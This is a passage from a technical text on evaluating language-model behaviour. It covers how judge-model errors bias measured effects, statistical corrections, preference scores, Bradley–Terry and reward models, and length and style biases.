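Suppose a judge gives one response a 7 with probability 0.1, an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.3. For another response, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. At temperature 0 both responses get an 8, but their weighted scores are 8.2 and 7.8.

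For a yes-or-no question, the analyst can record the judge's probability of "yes". The average over many responses estimates the same effect as sampling one label per response at temperature 1, but with less noise. Girrbach and colleagues found that both kinds of score matched or beat sampled ratings at picking the better of two responses, by up to five percentage points on average. But the probabilities of "yes" were mostly close to 0 or 1, so they correlated less well with people's graded ratings. Both methods require access to the judge's probabilities, which many services don't provide.

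Even a perfect judge measures only the property in its rubric. In the job-advice example, the effect measured with a perfect judge of "encourages quitting" would be +0.30 for the user's opinion and 0 for the polite greeting. To detect the greeting's effect on tone, the analyst would have to think of measuring bluntness and write a second rubric for it.

### User names in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes an audit of how the user's name, which ChatGPT can remember between conversations, affects its responses. The researchers generated responses to the same request for users with different names, such as John and Amanda. They asked GPT-4o whether the difference between the two responses reflected a harmful stereotype, without telling it which name went with which response. The judge also let them study patterns in real conversations without reading private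 chats.

Names had no effect on the overall quality of the responses. The judge found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases, rising to around 1% in some domains for older models. Stereotypes were more common in open-ended tasks with long responses, and most common when users asked for a story. The researchers also had the judge describe the differences in words, which revealed some they might not have thought to test. For example, stories for users with female-sounding names more often had female protagonists, which some users might welcome and others might not.

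To check the judge, the researchers had people rate the same public chats. On gender, the judge's answers matched the human ones more than 90% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because harmful stereotypes are so rare. If they occur in one typical conversation in a thousand, the answers of a judge that never reported any would match an accurate rater's 99.9% of the time.

Agreement was lower on race, and the judge also found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes. ChatGPT may produce fewer racial stereotypes, or the judge may miss more of them. The two rates alone don't show which is true, and OpenAI acknowledges that the judge's accuracy needs further work.

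### Repeating the judgment

A judge model can label the same response differently between runs. When Girrbach and colleagues asked for ten ratings of each response at temperature 0.7, the most consistent judges gave their own most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, while some others did so only 40% to 50% of the time.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models which of two responses was better, running 50 trials on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same task. This rate was zero for about a third of the tasks and reached 56% for one. The two responses were deliberately close in quality, and their order varied between trials, so the rate for clear-cut labels is probably lower. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

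Even smaller edits to a judge's prompt can affect its ratings. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added typos to five words of the prompt, inserted three line breaks, or replaced five words with synonyms. They used a statistical model to estimate each response's underlying quality, and measured how much the meaning of each rating varied between versions of the prompt. None of their seven judges stayed within the accepted limit of 0.10 on every criterion. When GPT-4o-mini rated summaries, the variation was 0.04 for relevance and 0.92 for factual consistency, so a judge that is stable on one criterion may be unstable on another.

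More detailed instructions often helped. For the naturalness of dialogue, they reduced GPT-4o's score from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking it to reason step by step reduced the score further to 0.01. The same request raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.21 to 0.47, so analysts should test such changes on their own judge. Choi and colleagues also found that replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one modestly improved how well ratings separated good responses from bad ones, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

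Averaging several judgments of the same response seems like an obvious solution, but it helps less than one might expect. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open models, with ten per item under each of three prompts. The models had to decide whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. When a model got an item wrong once, it tended to get it wrong again. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgments of the same item, $N$ judgments carry as much information as

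$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On items split evenly between right and wrong answers, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.50, even a thousand judgments would be worth less than two. An analyst with a fixed budget should therefore usually spend it on labeling more responses, not on relabeling the same ones.

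### The signed-error identity

More responses reduce the noise in an effect, but they can't remove errors that lean in one direction. Let $Y$ be the label from a trusted reference, such as a careful human rater, and let $\tilde{Y}$ be the judge's label. Each is 1 if the response has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The *signed error* in condition $j$ is the average difference between them:

$$b_j = \mathbb{E}[\tilde{Y} - Y \mid j]$$

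False positives raise the signed error and false negatives lower it. By this definition, the judge's average in each condition is the reference average plus the signed error. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\tilde{Y} \mid 1] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde{Y} \mid 0]}_{\text{measured effect}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid 1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid 0]}_{\text{true effect}} + (b_1 - b_0)$$

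The measured effect is therefore the true effect plus the difference in signed error. Errors of any size cancel if they are equal in both conditions. The derivation uses only averages, so it also covers numerical scores if the judge and the reference use the same scale. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) applies this identity to language-model experiments. Epidemiologists have long known its general form from tests that are more accurate for one group of patients than another.

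For yes-or-no labels, let $p_j$ be the true share of responses with the property, $\alpha_j$ the false-positive rate (the share of responses without the property that the judge labels "yes"), and $\beta_j$ the false-negative rate (the share of responses with the property that it labels "no"). Then

$$b_j = \alpha_j(1 - p_j) - \beta_j\,p_j$$

The signed error depends on $p_j$, so it can differ between conditions even if the judge's error rates don't. Suppose a judge of "encourages quitting" has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 5% in both conditions. Its signed error is +0.025 for the plain question, where half the answers encourage quitting, and −0.02 with the user's opinion, where 80% do. The measured effect is therefore 0.30 − 0.045 = 0.255. In general, if each error rate is the same in both conditions, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by $1 - \alpha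 - \beta$, here 0.85, so it shrinks but keeps its sign as long as the two rates add up to less than 1.

#### Errors that follow the wording

Hiding the condition from the judge doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because the driver changes the text that the judge reads. Suppose a blinded judge detects all blunt encouragement but misses one in five cases of courteous encouragement, and makes no other mistakes.

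| Prompt | True share encouraging | Missed by the judge | Judge's share | Measured effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 | | |
| With the user's opinion | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.74 | +0.28 | +0.30 |
| With a polite greeting | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.41 | −0.05 | 0 |

This judge is right at least 91% of the time in every condition, yet its labels show the greeting affecting the advice when it doesn't. With enough responses, this false effect would be statistically significant. The signed error in each condition can't exceed the share of wrong labels, so accuracy does limit how far off the measured effect can be. But if a judge is 92% accurate in both conditions, the effect could still be off by up to 16 points, 8 from each condition.

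#### A gain that looks like a loss

Small effects are the most vulnerable to judge errors that differ between conditions. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) considers companies that use a judge to decide whether to release a change to an AI product. In its example, the change raises the share of good responses from 63% to 65%, but the judge is three percentage points less likely to recognize a good response from the new version.

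| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good responses | 63% | 65% |
| Good responses that the judge passes | 90% | 87% |
| Bad responses that the judge passes | 5% | 5% |
| All responses that the judge passes | 58.55% | 58.30% |

A real gain of 2.0 points becomes a measured loss of 0.25 points. If the judge had recognized 90% of good responses from both versions, the measured gain would have been 1.7 points. Running more test cases would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. One possible cause of such a gap in recognition rates is self-preference, the tendency of some judges to favor text they wrote.

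A more accurate judge can distort an estimated effect more than a less accurate one if its errors fall mostly in one condition. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patient records with a true treatment effect of 1.0 (in log-odds). The least accurate of three labelers, which flipped 15% of labels at random, gave the closest estimate, 0.62. A labeler that was 93.6% accurate but missed positive cases mostly in the treatment group gave 0.37, and one that was 93.8% accurate but missed them mostly in the control group gave 1.43.

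### Crayton's three audits

Crayton looked for this problem in an experiment on whether models invent facts under pressure. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, under six prompt conditions. In the Neutral condition, for example, a follow-up message asks the model to reconsider its answer. In the Confidence condition, the message insists that the film exists and requests an answer without hedging. The experiment measured whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented subject.

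An automatic scorer labeled the responses using fixed rules and passed ambiguous ones to a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Crayton used another language model, Mistral Large 3, for the reference labels and MiniMax M3 as a second rater. Crayton didn't show either rater the automatic labels or the hypotheses. There were no human labels, so "error" here means disagreement with Mistral.

#### The same accuracy score, different errors

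One audit covered 288 responses, with 48 from each condition and equal numbers from each model. The automatic labels agreed with the reference on 92.4% of them, and the F1 score was 0.916. F1 is a common measure of accuracy that combines true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{2 \times 120}{2 \times 120 + 18 + 4} = 0.916$$

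Most researchers would accept a scorer with this result. The errors were unevenly spread, however.

| Condition | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | False-positive rate | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 27 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 33.3% | +14.6 |
| Soft cue | 7 | 1 | 3 | 37 | 2.6% | −4.2 |
| Neutral | 23 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 4.0% | +2.1 |
| Existence | 15 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 9.4% | +4.2 |
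| Confidence | 20 | 5 | 0 | 23 | 17.9% | +10.4 |
| Authority | 28 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 5.0% | +2.1 |

By the identity, these figures imply that the scorer overstates the difference between Confidence and Neutral by 10.4 − 2.1 = 8.3 points. But the counts are small, with the highest false-positive rate coming from 7 errors in 21 responses and the lowest from 1 in 38, and a test for any difference between the six rates was not significant (p = 0.11). The audit shows that a high F1 score is compatible with large differences in error rates between conditions, but it doesn't establish that these particular differences are real.

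Crayton also audited 550 responses chosen to include many difficult ones, and the scorer's F1 on this sample was only 0.669. Difficult samples are useful for finding out how a scorer fails, but not for estimating how often it fails in the full experiment. In the Neutral condition, for instance, 67% of the scorer's positive labels were correct in the difficult sample and 96% in the balanced one.

#### Matched cases

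The most direct audit used 300 matched cases, each pairing one model with one question. In every case, both raters labeled the responses to the same four follow-up prompts, for a total of 1,200 responses. Comparing the effect under the automatic labels with the effect under the reference labels therefore didn't require estimating error rates.

| Comparison | Automatic scorer | Mistral (95% interval) | MiniMax | Scorer minus Mistral (95% interval) |
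|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-only vs. Neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to 7.8) | +2.3 | +7.0 (1.3 to 12.8) |
| Confidence vs. Neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (2.1 to 11.8) | +10.7 | +4.3 (0.3 to 8.5) |
| Confidence vs. Existence and directness | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 | +0.3 (−3.3 to 4.0) |

In the Certainty-only condition, the follow-up message expresses confidence in the model's knowledge. According to the automatic scorer, this made unsupported claims 9.3 points more common. The increase was only 2.3 points under both raters' labels, and the interval under Mistral's labels includes zero. Someone who relied on the F1 score would have reported an effect that is mostly scoring error.

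The other two comparisons kept their sign. For Confidence against Neutral, the scorer overstated the effect by 4.3 points if Mistral's labels are correct, but by only 0.6 points if MiniMax's are. The two raters disagreed on just 4.75% of the responses, which was enough to change the scorer's apparent error. Without human labels, it is unclear which rater's labels are closer to those a careful person would give.

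In the final comparison, the second prompt tells the model to assume that the subject exists, so a made-up detail may be what the user asked for. Better labels can't make this comparison neutral, because the two prompts set different tasks.

### Changing the judge

A matched audit with two raters takes a lot of work, and Crayton's required 2,400 ratings. An easier check is to relabel all the responses with a different judge and see whether the effect changes.

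Yang and Wang used eight language models to rescore student essays from a trial of a reading program with 5,494 first- and second-graders. The program had an effect of 0.44 when human graders scored the essays, but between 0.19 and 0.35 when the models did, using the same analysis. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones (0.73) gave a fairly modest effect, while the model that gave the largest effect, 0.35, had a correlation of 0.65. Agreement with human graders on individual essays was therefore a poor guide to which model would measure the effect best. When Yang and Wang repeated the test on a study of Russian state television, some models' results reversed the original conclusion.

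Sometimes the judge labels the driver instead of the outcome. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used logs from 15 deployed models to estimate how a refusal affects the chance that the user sends another message. Whether the user continued is easy to observe, but a judge had to decide which responses were refusals. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to what users do next, they pull the estimated effect toward zero but can't reverse its sign.

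A second judge agreed with the original labels on 89% of responses. Using the second judge's labels instead changed the estimated effect for an early version of GPT-4 from −17.4 to −13.8 points. For the open model Vicuna-13b, the effect shrank from −7.1 to −1.8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The other six significant effects stayed significant, although the new intervals were calculated as if every conversation were independent, which can make them too narrow.

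If two judge models produce different estimates of an effect, at least one estimate is wrong. Matching estimates may still share an error, for example because both judges miss encouragement more often when it is courteous. Detecting a shared error requires comparing the judges' labels with trusted labels.

### Correcting the effect

An analyst can use reference labels for a sample of the responses to estimate the judge's errors and subtract them. There are several ways to do this, each relying on different assumptions.

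#### Sensitivity and specificity

The oldest method comes from medical screening. *Sensitivity* is the share of true positives that the judge labels "yes", and *specificity* is the share of true negatives that it labels "no". If the judge labels a share $\tilde{p}$ of all responses "yes", the corrected share is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\tilde{p} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

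In Schultzberg's example, this gives (0.583 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.65 for the new version and 0.63 for the old one, which recovers the true gain of 2.0 points. The correction works only if the analyst estimates the judge's accuracy separately for each version. Using the old version's sensitivity for both would change the measured loss from 0.25 points to 0.29.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty in these accuracy estimates. Let $n$ be the number of responses that only the judge labels, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the numbers of positive and negative responses in the reference sample. Writing $q_1$ for sensitivity and $q_0$ for specificity, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

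$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\dfrac{\tilde{p}(1-\tilde{p})}{n} + (1-\hat{p})^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat{p}^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}$$

Labeling more responses with the judge reduces only the first term. Suppose that in Schultzberg's example the judge labels an unlimited number of responses, and people label 100 good and 100 bad responses from each version. The 95% interval for the gain still extends about 7 points in each direction. Narrowing that to 2 points would take about 5,300 human labels, compared with about 8,800 without the judge. The judge therefore saves about 40% of the human labeling, far less than one might expect from its low price.

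An analyst can get a more precise estimate from the same number of reference labels by choosing carefully which responses to label. In this example, most of the uncertainty comes from sensitivity, so labeling more good responses than bad ones would be better. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten responses of each type, then using the estimated error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

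Crayton applied the correction to the comparison between Confidence and Neutral, using 48 reference labels per condition from the balanced audit. The estimated effect fell from +11.3 to +3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Mistral's labels for the matched cases had given an estimate of +7.0 points with a much narrower interval. The correction moved the estimate in the right direction but left it too uncertain to support any conclusion.

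#### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* estimates the signed error directly. The analyst draws a random sample of responses in each condition, obtains reference labels for them, and computes

$$\hat{p}_j = \text{judge's average in condition } j - \text{estimated signed error in condition } j$$

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 responses per condition and finds encouragement in 51% of them with the driver and 40% without it. People then label 100 more responses from each condition. Compared with their labels, the judge has 8 false positives and 1 false negative with the driver, a signed error of +0.07. It has 2 of each without the driver, a signed error of 0. Subtracting these errors gives corrected shares of 44% and 40%, so the effect falls from 11 points to 4. The interval around the corrected effect extends about 8 points in each direction, mostly because there are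 so few human labels.

This method makes no assumption about why or how the judge makes mistakes, but it requires the labeled responses to be a random sample from the same conditions. Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the labeled sample has a different mix of positives and negatives. For a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, the signed error is −0.025 if half of the responses are positive and −0.07 if 80% are. The correction by sensitivity and specificity still works when the mix differs, as long as those two rates stay the same.

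*Design-based supervised learning* is similar but can handle unequal sampling. The analyst may want to label more of the difficult responses, where the judge is most likely to be wrong. Let $\pi_i$ be the known probability of choosing response $i$ for labeling, and let $R_i$ be 1 if the analyst chose it and 0 otherwise. The corrected label is

$$\tilde{Y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \tilde{Y}_i)$$

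A labeled response that had a 10% chance of selection counts ten times because it also represents nine similar responses that nobody checked. The analyst can then use these corrected labels like ordinary ones, for example in a regression that also adjusts for prompt topic. If selection probabilities are very low, a few heavily weighted errors can make the result unstable.

#### Correcting without reference labels

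Researchers can also estimate error rates without reference labels, from how repeated judgments of the same items vary. Zhang and Martinez developed a model that does this while allowing for correlated mistakes. An older model that treats the judgments as independent gave 95% intervals for the false-positive rate that missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings they tried. Their own model's intervals contained that value 90% of the time on the evenly split items.

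This saves a lot of labeling but fits the problem here poorly, because their version for treatment effects assumes that the judge's error rates are the same with and without the treatment. That assumption fails if a driver changes how easy the responses are to judge, and repeated judgments alone can't reveal the failure.

### When careful people disagree

All of these corrections assume the reference label is correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. But careful people often disagree about open-ended text. Yagubyan cites earlier research in which human evaluators of generated text were inconsistent in about 20% of paired comparisons.

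Some disagreement comes from a vague rubric. One rater may count "It could be a great move once you have savings" as encouragement while another doesn't. The analyst can fix this by splitting the property in two, for example into "recommends quitting now" and "recommends quitting under some condition". Raters may also understand the rubric and still disagree, for example about whether a story reflects a harmful stereotype. The analyst then has to decide what the reference label should be, and that choice can change the measured effect.

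Suppose a driver makes 20% of the answers warmer, and the share of raters who consider these answers encouraging rises from 40% to 60%. The other answers stay the same.

| Reference label | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| The majority's label | +20 points |
| The share of raters who say "yes" | +4 points |
| "Yes" only if all raters agree | 0 |

The majority label exaggerates a modest change because these answers cross the 50% line. Requiring agreement hides the change completely. For advice, the share of raters seems most sensible, since it estimates how likely a reader is to take the answer as encouragement. It also matches a judge's yes-probability better than a forced label does.

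The analyst can estimate the average share without a panel for every response by assigning each response to one rater chosen at random and averaging the labels. The same number of labels then covers more responses. The signed-error identity and prediction-powered inference still hold, because both use only averages. Sensitivity and specificity no longer have a clear meaning, because they require each response to be either positive or negative.

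An average can still hide differences between raters, so the effect is worth reporting for each rater or group of raters as well. Crayton also calculated the range each effect could take if the reference share in each condition were off by up to five points, which is close to the rate at which the two raters disagreed. The effect of Certainty-only could then range from −7.7 to +12.3 points, and that of Confidence against Neutral from −3.0 to +17.0. Only the comparison with Existence and directness, at −26.7 to −6.7, would be certain to keep its sign.

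## Preference scores and reward models

A judge that detects encouragement can show that a driver made encouragement more common, but not whether the advice got better or worse. To find out, analysts ask people or models which of two responses they prefer, then summarize the choices as a number called a *preference score*.

### Win rates and the Bradley–Terry model

The simplest preference score is the *win rate*. Raters compare a response written with the driver to one written without it, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the first. A rate of 50% means raters favor neither condition on average.

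Calculating a win rate requires a rule for ties. Suppose the driver's responses win 20% of comparisons, lose 10% and tie in the other 70%. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 55%, while leaving ties out gives 67%.

If the rater is a judge model, the order of the two responses also affects the verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, showed each pair in both orders. On overall quality, the judges gave consistent verdicts in only 70.3% of comparisons. They chose whichever response came first in 16.4% and whichever came second in 5.4%. Analysts therefore often collect verdicts in both orders.

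With more than two conditions, win rates become hard to read, because each one describes a single pair. The *Bradley–Terry model* replaces them with one score $r$ per response (or per model or condition), chosen so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1, and the scores differ by $\ln 3$, or 1.10. If B also beats C 75% of the time, A's score is 2.20 above C's. The model predicts that A beats C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if no rater compared them. That prediction can be wrong, because raters might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its warmth, and no single score can represent such a cycle.

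*Chatbot Arena* describes the best-known source of these comparisons, a free website where users ask a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and ranks the models by those scores. Small gaps in such rankings can be fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing a very small, deliberately chosen fraction of the votes could change the order at the top.

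### Reward models

A *reward model* predicts such preferences. It is usually a language model trained on many comparisons, and it returns a number $R(x, y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training raises the Bradley–Terry probability of the choices that the raters made. The reward model can then score any response without a second response or a human rater. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, and an analyst can use them as a readout.

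Only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the predicted preferences, so an average reward of zero is not a neutral point. Two reward models may also use different scales, so an effect of 0.5 under one and 2.0 under another could be equally large. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of that model's scores makes the effects easier to compare.

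Raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so training a reward model only determines the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every score for one prompt wouldn't change any predicted choice. When the driver being tested is a sentence in the prompt, the analyst should therefore give the reward model the same prompt for both conditions, normally the one without the sentence. Otherwise the score could change even if the response didn't.

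### Importance as a change in preference

With the reward as the readout, the importance of a driver is

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x, Y(1))] - \mathbb{E}[R(x, Y(0))]$$

This is closer to reliance than the other substitutes are, because the reward takes the place of performance. Log-probability shifts and behavioral distances don't show whether a change made the behavior better or worse, and a label such as "encourages quitting" adds only the direction of the change. A preference score does rate the change as better or worse, but the standard is a rater's taste. Two raters with different tastes can disagree without either being wrong, because there is no correct answer of the kind that loss-based importance relies on.

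In the job-advice example, suppose a rater gives the three kinds of answer the quality scores in the second column.

| Kind of answer | Quality | Plain question | With the user's opinion | With a polite greeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt encouragement | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Courteous encouragement | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Discouragement | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| **Average quality** | | **0.53** | **0.42** | **0.63** |

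The opinion's effect is −0.11 and the greeting's is +0.10, so the two drivers look about equally strong but opposite in sign. On the encouragement readout, the opinion's effect is 0.30 and the greeting has none.

Using win rates with the same quality scores changes the result again. If the rater always picks the better answer and splits ties evenly, answers written with the opinion win 34.5% of comparisons against answers to the plain question, and answers written with the greeting win 56.3%. These rates are 15.5 and 6.3 points from an even split. The greeting's effect shrinks relative to the opinion's because the greeting helps mainly by replacing blunt answers with courteous ones, a gain of 0.4 in quality, and a win counts the same whether the gap is 0.4 or 0.1.

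A preference score can also stay the same when the model's behavior changes a lot. Suppose an instruction to be supportive makes the model encourage quitting every time, courteously in 82.5% of answers and bluntly in 17.5%. The average quality is 0.825 × 0.6 + 0.175 × 0.2 = 0.53, the same as for the plain question, because the better tone offsets the worse advice. Yet the share of answers that encourage quitting has risen from 50% to 100%.

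A preference also doesn't identify the property behind it. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared answers from a language model with real answers from an online platform. They found the model's direct answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons, yet preferred them in 60.4%. Someone who saw only the preferences could easily have guessed that the annotators found the model's answers more human-like. Each annotator made both judgments on the same screen, so one may have influenced the other.

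### The utility–behavior gap

Models also have preferences of a kind, in that they choose fairly consistently when asked which of two outcomes is better. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these choices affect how well a model writes. Their experiment uses the model's own preferences to determine the driver and the preferences of a panel of judge models as the readout.

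Zhou and Ackerman first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or some number of another animal. From these choices they estimated a *utility* for each outcome, using a model closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing, so the rankings were coherent.

Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three judge models compared the two texts in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority decided which text won. There were 8,400 pairs of texts.

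Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons in the same way, to check that the tasks and judges could detect an effect at all. All the win rates below exclude ties.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Win rate of the first (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Exhortation to do well | No exhortation | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
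| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

The exhortation improved the texts in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcomes improved them in none. Larger gaps in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essays. The models had room to improve, because the exhortation easily beat the same prompt that the preferred outcomes failed to beat.

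A win rate near 50% could still result from changes that cancel out, so Zhou and Ackerman also measured features of the texts. With the exhortation, essays grew by 0.46 standard deviations, or about 17 words, and used more rare words. A separate language model that wasn't told the conditions also rated their arguments as deeper. With the preferred outcomes, essay length changed by 0.01 standard deviations, and no feature changed significantly after correction for multiple tests. These measurements are consistent with the win rate, which makes the null result more convincing than the win rate alone would.

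The positive result is harder to interpret because the panel tended to prefer longer essays. Length probably doesn't fully explain the result, since the ratings for depth and coherence rose even after adjustment for word count. But these ratings come from a language model too, and it may share some of the panel's preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes don't show that those outcomes motivate a model. Their evidence is about writing quality, and they cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and some of their refusals. A model's preferences can therefore matter for one measured behavior and not for another.

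### Length and style

The panel's preference for longer essays is an example of a common problem. Raters may prefer a response for its length or layout, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that it gives better advice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which always choosing the longer response matched about 57% of human votes in two large collections of comparisons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

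Judge models can exaggerate people's preference for longer responses. *PRIMEAPE* found that GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while two small models favored them by about 2 points less. If a driver makes responses longer, a judge that exaggerates this preference inflates the scores in the condition with the driver but not in the one without it.

In extreme cases, surface features can make a judge worse than guessing. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judge models on questions where the more polished answer was deliberately the worse one. The judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, whereas always choosing the shorter answer would have matched them 79.9% of the time. A small classifier trained on the judges' internal activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence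 of length and other surface features. The activations contained useful information that the judges' verdicts did not reflect.

#### Adjusting for style

The usual remedy is to add style to the Bradley–Terry model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did this with votes from the website:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}} \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

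Here $\beta$ is a model's strength and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. Dividing by the total length makes a 20-token gap count much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens ($|z| = 0.33$) than between answers of 500 and 520 ($|z| = 0.02$). The style features also included headers, lists and bold text, but length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

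*MedArena* (2026), which collects votes from clinicians, makes a similar adjustment and also accounts for citations. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* does the same for loading time. These adjustments can remove too much, because an answer that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be better. Part of the effect the regression attributes to length could therefore come from quality. Arena, the organization behind the leaderboard, later added controls for sentiment and still describes the analysis as observational.

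Adjusting for length also changes which effect of a driver is measured. If the analyst randomizes when the driver is present, length can't distort the estimate of the driver's total effect on preference; it is one of the ways the driver acts. Suppose the sentence "Explain your reasoning" adds 200 words to each answer and raises the win rate to 60%. The unadjusted win rate correctly describes how much raters prefer the new answers. An adjusted win rate describes how much they would prefer them if length made no difference, which requires the regression to separate the effect of the extra words from the effect of the explanation they contain.

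### Rewriting a response twice

A more direct way to find out what a reward model rewards is to change one property of a response and keep the rest the same. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to make these changes and corrects for that model's mistakes.

The naive method compares the average reward of responses that have a property with the average of those that don't. This fails when the property tends to occur with something else that affects the reward. If negative film reviews also contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will appear to penalize negativity.

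A language model can rewrite each review with the opposite sentiment, so that each rewrite can be compared with its own original, but the model also makes changes that nobody requested. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction was. Reber and colleagues therefore have the model rewrite each rewrite back to the original sentiment, and they compare the two rewritten versions.

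They tested the method with a property that shouldn't matter, whether a review starts with a vowel, after adding typos to the reviews that did. One review received these rewards:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate, zero, because neither contains typos. As the researchers added more typos across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

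In symbols, let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of response $y$ that has the property if $w = 1$ and lacks it if $w = 0$. For a response that starts with the property, the estimate is

$$R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

For a response that starts without it, the analyst rewrites in the opposite order, and the final estimate averages over all responses. Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average if the unrequested changes have the same distribution in both directions and their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of everything else.

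Rewrites that change length could easily violate the first assumption. A rewriting model may add headings whenever it lengthens an answer and drop them whenever it shortens one, and the measured effect of length would then include the effect of headings. The effect also depends on the rewriting instruction, because a model can lengthen an answer with useful detail or with padding. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that no ground truth exists for the quality of a rewrite, so someone has to read a sample of the rewrites and judge them.

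On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the reported "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. A later paper, *One Bias After Another* (2026), however, varied the length of correct answers to the same questions and found a significant length-related bias in every reward model it tested. An older model gave higher scores to long answers, while some newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, gave higher scores to short wrong answers than to correct ones.

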